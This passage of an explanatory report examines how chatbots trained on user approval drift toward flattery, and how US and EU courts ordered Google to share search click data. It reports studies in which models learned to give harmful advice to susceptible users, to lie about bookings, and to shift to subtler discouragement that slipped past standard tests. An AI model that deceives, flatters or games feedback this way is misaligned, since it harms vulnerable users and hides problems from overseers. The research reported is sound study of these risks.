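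The same arithmetic makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users looked no worse than the original. An average over all users, like those companies use to compare versions, could even improve slightly.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even at 75% of the data, but it improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. In the booking scenario, however, the filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but taught it to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

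The researchers found similar behaviour in several Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't limited to one small model.

### What simulated users cannot show

Williams and colleagues set up language models to play gullible people who approve of harmful advice. The experiment shows how training responds to that kind of feedback, but not how many real people would give it, how strongly they would react, or whether they would regret it and leave. Real people may also reveal less about themselves than a written background does. The researchers acknowledge that they had no real users, and say that training models this way on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of people behaves roughly as they assumed.

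The available figures don't show how large that minority is. After August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of a sample of users, and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most at risk include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. People in these groups may not reward a chatbot for bad advice, and people without these problems sometimes do.

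*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers some of what the earlier simulations couldn't, because it uses data from real users. Meta trained a much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, partly on feedback from Meta AI chatbot users. People can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. Meta trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. It then randomly assigned users to three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

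| Weight on hearts | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +28% |

If the usual rate is one heart in 1,000 replies, a 28% rise means about 1.3 in 1,000. Meta says in its introduction that helpfulness and safety held up alongside this gain, but the later results show both scores falling as the reward for hearts was given more weight. Helpfulness fell slightly at the lower weight and more at the higher one.

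The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. When the researchers optimized too heavily for the reward, the model started ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people in the log often attached a heart when they said goodbye. The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when refusing was right.

Meta's experiment confirms that real feedback can shift a large model towards pleasing people, and that giving the feedback more weight increases the effect. The published results compare averages, so they don't show whether the model treated susceptible users differently.

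*Who's in Charge?* (2026) addresses that question more directly, using thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers picked out conversations that might weaken people's control over their own lives and calculated how often they were rated thumbs-up. People tended to rate them favourably, at least in the short term, and did so consistently across subjects. The researchers warn that training preference models on such ratings could create bad incentives. They don't show that anyone has done so, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. But the ratings are evidence that real people sometimes approve of the kind of conversation that Williams and colleagues had to simulate.

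### Why developers use this feedback anyway

The case for user feedback resembles Lehman's case for clicks. Han and colleagues point out that paid raters follow a company's guidelines and may not share users' priorities. User feedback costs almost nothing and keeps up with what people ask. Frik, Bernd and colleagues add in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) that a good feedback tool can reveal problems after release and increase people's trust. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

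The reward model can also be useful when nobody trains an assistant on it. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users later gave. Meta can therefore spot a version that people will like less before releasing it, although Han and colleagues advise using the score only alongside checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

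They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to stay. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher in someone's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that they were still using the chatbot in the second week. As with Yahoo's quick clickers, this may partly reflect the kind of person who gives hearts.

Only one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, and the hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the chatbot. This makes it hard to assume that users' feedback is representative, although Frik and colleagues describe it as potentially so. Better feedback tools might help. Their review of existing tools found that people had trouble finding them, that the wording was unclear, and that designers paid little attention to what users get in return.

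Dai and colleagues propose letting willing users correct each step of an AI search, for example by removing a bad source before the engine writes its answer. This would show engineers which step had failed, and users could earn money by sharing their corrections. For other users, a software agent would imitate their preferences and give feedback on their behalf. But an agent that learned from a user's past approval would probably favor flattering answers, as the user did, so its feedback wouldn't be an independent check.

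After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
- It would give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over bad behaviour even if users in a trial liked it.
- It would let some volunteers try updates early and comment on them.
- It would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The second promise deals most directly with what went wrong, because it lets the company overrule the log with a judgment from outside it. Whether the last promise would help depends on how the company measures long-term satisfaction, because HH would have scored well on return visits.

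In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. A Stanford psychiatrist whose laboratory compared it with GPT-4o said it was better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A version like HH, which people were more likely to use every day, would have helped to meet that goal, although the memo, as the newspaper describes it, contains no request to bring back flattery.

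## The orders to share Google's click data

A service that gains users also gains records of what they do, and those records may help it improve and gain more users. Courts and regulators worry about this cycle when one search engine already has most of the users. A federal court in Washington and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have ordered Google to share some of these records with competitors.

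### Why the log counts as an asset

The Commission's full reasons run to more than 300 pages, and the marketing news site PPC Land has described them in detail. The Commission puts Google's worldwide share of searches at about 90% and Bing's at about 5%, so Google gets about 18 searches for every one that Bing gets. It regards the resulting gap in data as a considerable barrier to competitors.

A small engine could use Google's log to find pages that people click on Google but that its own index lacks. It could also learn which results suit a query that its own users rarely type, when to show pictures or a direct answer, and what people usually search for next. The Commission thinks AI chatbots need this data too. In its view, competitors' language models are good, but Google's chatbots are better at finding things on the web because of what Google has learned from its searchers.

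Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had kept its monopoly illegally through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $20 billion a year for these contracts, according to Business Standard. If the contracts brought in searchers, they also brought in their clicks, so ending them would still leave Google with data it had gained partly by breaking the law.

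### The American order

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered a final judgment that December. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) lists Google's main duties: to share certain user data, disclose information about its search index, and supply competitors with search results and text advertisements (syndication). Mehta refused to ban all payments for default placement or to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also refused to make Google share advertising data, because the government hadn't given enough evidence that this would increase competition.

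To get the data, a company has to meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete with Google. It must requalify every year, because Mehta feared that some companies would take the data and then drop their plans. The remedies also cover AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics, and Mehta expected OpenAI to requalify as easily as Microsoft.

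Business Standard describes the shared search data as a one-time snapshot. If so, the data would help a competitor learn lasting patterns, such as the link between "dr" and "dvm", but not recognize when a query's meaning changes overnight, as it did for "nice pictures".

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend data sharing and syndication in the meantime. It argued that these measures could threaten users' privacy and hurt advertisers, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. Mehta refused on 7 May, but only because sharing was still months away and so couldn't cause immediate harm. He wrote that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The government must give the court 45 days' notice before any sharing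 starts, and Google can then ask again for a suspension.

Preparations have been slow. Mehta expressed concern about the delays at a hearing on 30 October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In mid-November, a technical committee that helps oversee the remedies was still advising him on syndication to AI companies.

The order could change on appeal. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling, while the government wants it to tell Mehta to consider harsher remedies (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026. The court scheduled it for January instead (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

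### The European order

The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer search data to competing engines since March 2024. Google set up a licensing programme, but its only customer had bought just a small sample. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission therefore specified what Google must share and how (case DMA.100209). The decision is binding, and sharing must begin in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

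An applicant must have offered a search engine in the EU for two years, or be a newer company with more than €50 million in investment. Both need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Google argued that chatbots were virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that a chatbot with a search function has to crawl, index and rank pages like any other search engine, so it qualifies.

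The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a page of questions and answers, explains that recipients may use the data to improve their ranking, index, understanding of queries and the search function of a chatbot. They may not use it to train a general-purpose AI model, build profiles of consumers, improve advertising or systematically copy Google's results. They can keep each record for 13 months, the same period of click data that Navboost uses.

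The first table in this account listed what an engine might record when a woman searched for cellar spiders. If she had been using Google in the EU, a competitor would get something like this:

| What Google recorded | What a competitor would get |
|---|---|
| The query | The same words, if the query passes the privacy tests |
| 21:14:02, her town, phone | The day, her region or country, phone |
| Ten links and a row of pictures, in order | The same, with positions |
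| A click on result 2 and a return after 40 seconds | The click, with the 40 seconds replaced by a range |
| A click on result 4 and no return | The same |
| Her search for "cellar spider bite" the next evening | A separate record with nothing to link it to the first |

Competitors will get clicks and dwell times from Google, but not data showing whether users return. Google must remove anything that identifies the user and can link at most three queries, only when one clearly follows from another. A competitor therefore can't use this data to calculate sessions per user or absence time, the measures that Bing and Yahoo developed, and would have to judge loyalty from its own users.

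Google must also show where advertisements appeared and whether people clicked them, but not which web pages the advertisements led to. The Commission gives the example of the search "odm", which could refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. If 70% of people click a hockey advertisement, 10% an ordinary hockey link and 20% an ordinary link about manufacturers, someone who saw only the ordinary links would conclude that two-thirds of people wanted manufacturers. A competitor that also has the advertising data can see that most people clicked an advertisement, but it still has to guess that the advertisement was about hockey.

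### Why Google's filter removed the rare queries

Google's original programme shared a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. A second rule withheld the figures for a result unless at least five signed-in users had seen it under the same conditions. According to Google, the two rules removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries, but only 30% to 40% of all searches.

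Those figures are compatible because a few queries are very common and a huge number are rare. Suppose people make 1,000 searches, of which 650 use one of 30 popular queries and the other 350 each use a unique query. A filter that drops the 350 removes 35% of the searches but 92% of the distinct queries. Operators of small search engines lose most from such a filter, because their own logs already contain the popular queries and they need Google's data for the rest.

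The Commission replaced Google's test of whole queries with a test of their parts. Each word, name or address in a query must have appeared in the searches of more than 50 signed-in users over 13 months. The query "Are cellar spiders dangerous to hamsters" would probably fail Google's test, since few people type exactly that, but pass the new one, because all of its words are common.

| | Google's programme | The Commission's order |
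|---|---|---|
| Test of the query | 30 users typed the whole query | More than 50 users typed each part, and the query isn't unusually long |
| Different queries removed by the user threshold | 90% to 100% | 10% to 20% |
| Form of the data | Totals and averages for a quarter | Single searches, in daily batches |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days |
| Finest location | Country | Regions of about 150,000 to 800,000 people |
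| Behaviour | Clicks | Clicks, returns, viewing times, hovering and scrolls |

Google charged between €1.6 million and €9.9 million for a full quarter's data, depending on the buyer's revenue. It must now generally charge its cost of sharing the data, plus a limited return.

Competitors will have to pass an independent audit before they receive any data. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that markets itself on privacy, has asked who will check the costs and filtering figures that Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). PPC Land notes that the Commission may audit the costs, but this is weaker than requiring an audit every year. Google also has a reason to make the data less useful, since it earns little from sharing it and sharing helps its competitors.

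### Can the records identify people?

Google says the order endangers its users' privacy. Its best evidence is a test of the Commission's April draft, in which Google says it identified several people in under two hours. In 2006, AOL published search logs with names replaced by numbers, and journalists still identified people by reading all the queries under one number.

The Commission replied that the two hours were part of at least two months of work by 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts. It said they had picked unusual queries and hadn't shown that they could find a chosen person, identify people from random records or identify large numbers of people. It added that they had worked without the security controls that recipients must have. This last point seems the weakest, because a contract offers little protection once someone has stolen the data.

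The final order is stricter than the draft that Google tested. A record can include a person's language, location and type of device only if at least 1,000 signed-in users who searched that day share all three, up from 50 in the draft. If a region has too few such users, Google must give only the country, and if the country has too few, Google must drop the record. The Commission also removed exact times and screen measurements, which Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* describes as common ways to recognise a person or device. Recipients must keep the data apart from their other records, so that nobody can match the two.

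Some risk remains. Google found about 2,400 queries in one week of European data that contained both a name and an exact address. The Commission called such queries exceedingly rare, and they are a tiny share of the total, but at that rate there would be about 125,000 a year. The 50-user test should remove many of them, since few people's home addresses appear in that many users' searches. Google and the Wolters Kluwer analysis both point out that the test won't catch a query that combines ordinary words in a way only one person would.

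The two sides also disagree about whose privacy the rule protects. If a man searches for his neighbour's name, the Commission requires Google to hide the man's identity, but the neighbour's name may stay in the data. Ordinary data protection law then governs what the recipient does with it. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* points out that a national data protection authority might find the safeguards inadequate even if Google follows them exactly, a problem the decision does not resolve.

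Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the order and to suspend it while the case continues, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). If the court suspends the order, sharing won't start in January.

### How much would more clicks help?

The Commission states that Google's data would let other search engines improve their results, but its public explanation doesn't estimate by how much. Companies that might receive the data rated the importance of dwell time at 4.2 out of 5 and data on advertisements at 4.4. These ratings show what the companies want, and they have an obvious interest in asking for a lot of data.

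A rough calculation shows where extra clicks should matter most. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each click favours the better of two pages 55% of the time and that clicks are independent. If Google has 18 times as many clicks as Bing, the chance that the better page gets a majority is:

| Bing's clicks on the two pages | Google's clicks | Better page leads in Bing's log | Better page leads in Google's log |
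|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 1,800 | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 18,000 | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |

With only ten clicks, another 23% of cases are ties. Google's log would help Bing a great deal in the first row and very little in the last. A much smaller engine would benefit on more queries because it has fewer clicks on every query.

Even Google has almost no clicks for many queries. Over 13 months, between 80% and 90% of distinct queries worldwide were each entered by only one user. Click data can help with those queries only if a model learns patterns from other queries that also apply to them.

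The evidence on how much data such a model needs is mixed. RankEmbed's small training set suggests that a competitor might not need all of Google's log, but a small log might never have revealed the "dvm" pattern. Volume alone may not be enough either, since models did worse than BM25 on Baidu's data, though the choice of test pages may explain much of that.

A search company could measure the benefit of more click data by training the same ranker on 1%, 10% and 100% of its log. Raters would then grade the results of each version, with separate scores for common and rare queries. If the scores stopped rising at 10%, the full log would be worth little more to a competitor than a tenth of it. The company would have to repeat the test for different kinds of ranker, since one that relies on stored clicks will probably need more data than one built on a language model.

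### Better rankings or borrowed ones

Sharing the data could improve competitors' rankings, but it could also make them more like Google's, because the data contains people's reactions to the results Google chose to show. The second effect is inferred from how clicks work, and its size is unknown. The closest thing to a test is an experiment in which Google planted pages as results for nonsense queries, and Bing later showed those pages for a few of the queries.

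In the thousand-search example, two pages are equally useful, but Google's log has 270 clicks on the one it put first and 150 on the other. A competitor that had ranked them the other way round would switch to Google's order if it trained on Google's raw clicks. Someone who then checked both engines would see the same page on top and might take this as independent confirmation that it is better.

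The European data would let a more careful competitor avoid part of this problem, because each record includes the positions of the results and how long people viewed them. But the competitor won't get Google's algorithms or the scores behind its rankings. Without them, it may mistake the appeal of a well-known site for the effect of a high position, like the two-tower models that lacked some of the old ranker's information. It can also learn Google users' attraction to alarming titles, which correcting for position doesn't remove.

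Some of what competitors inherit will be useful. When Google moves a reliable page to the top, as it did for the query about the Holocaust, more people click that page, and an engine that learns from those clicks may promote it too. The competitor would pick up Google's judgments this way, including the mistaken ones, without knowing that anyone had made them.

The ban on copying results and the five-year limit on each company's access should encourage competitors to develop their own methods, but a ranker trained on the data in permitted ways could still learn to order pages as Google does. Once sharing starts, a competitor could check for this by training one ranker with Google's records and another without them. It could compare how closely each follows Google's order and how often each puts a correct page first on questions with known answers. If the ranker trained with Google's records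 follows Google's order much more closely but is no more accurate, it has mostly learned to imitate Google's rankings.
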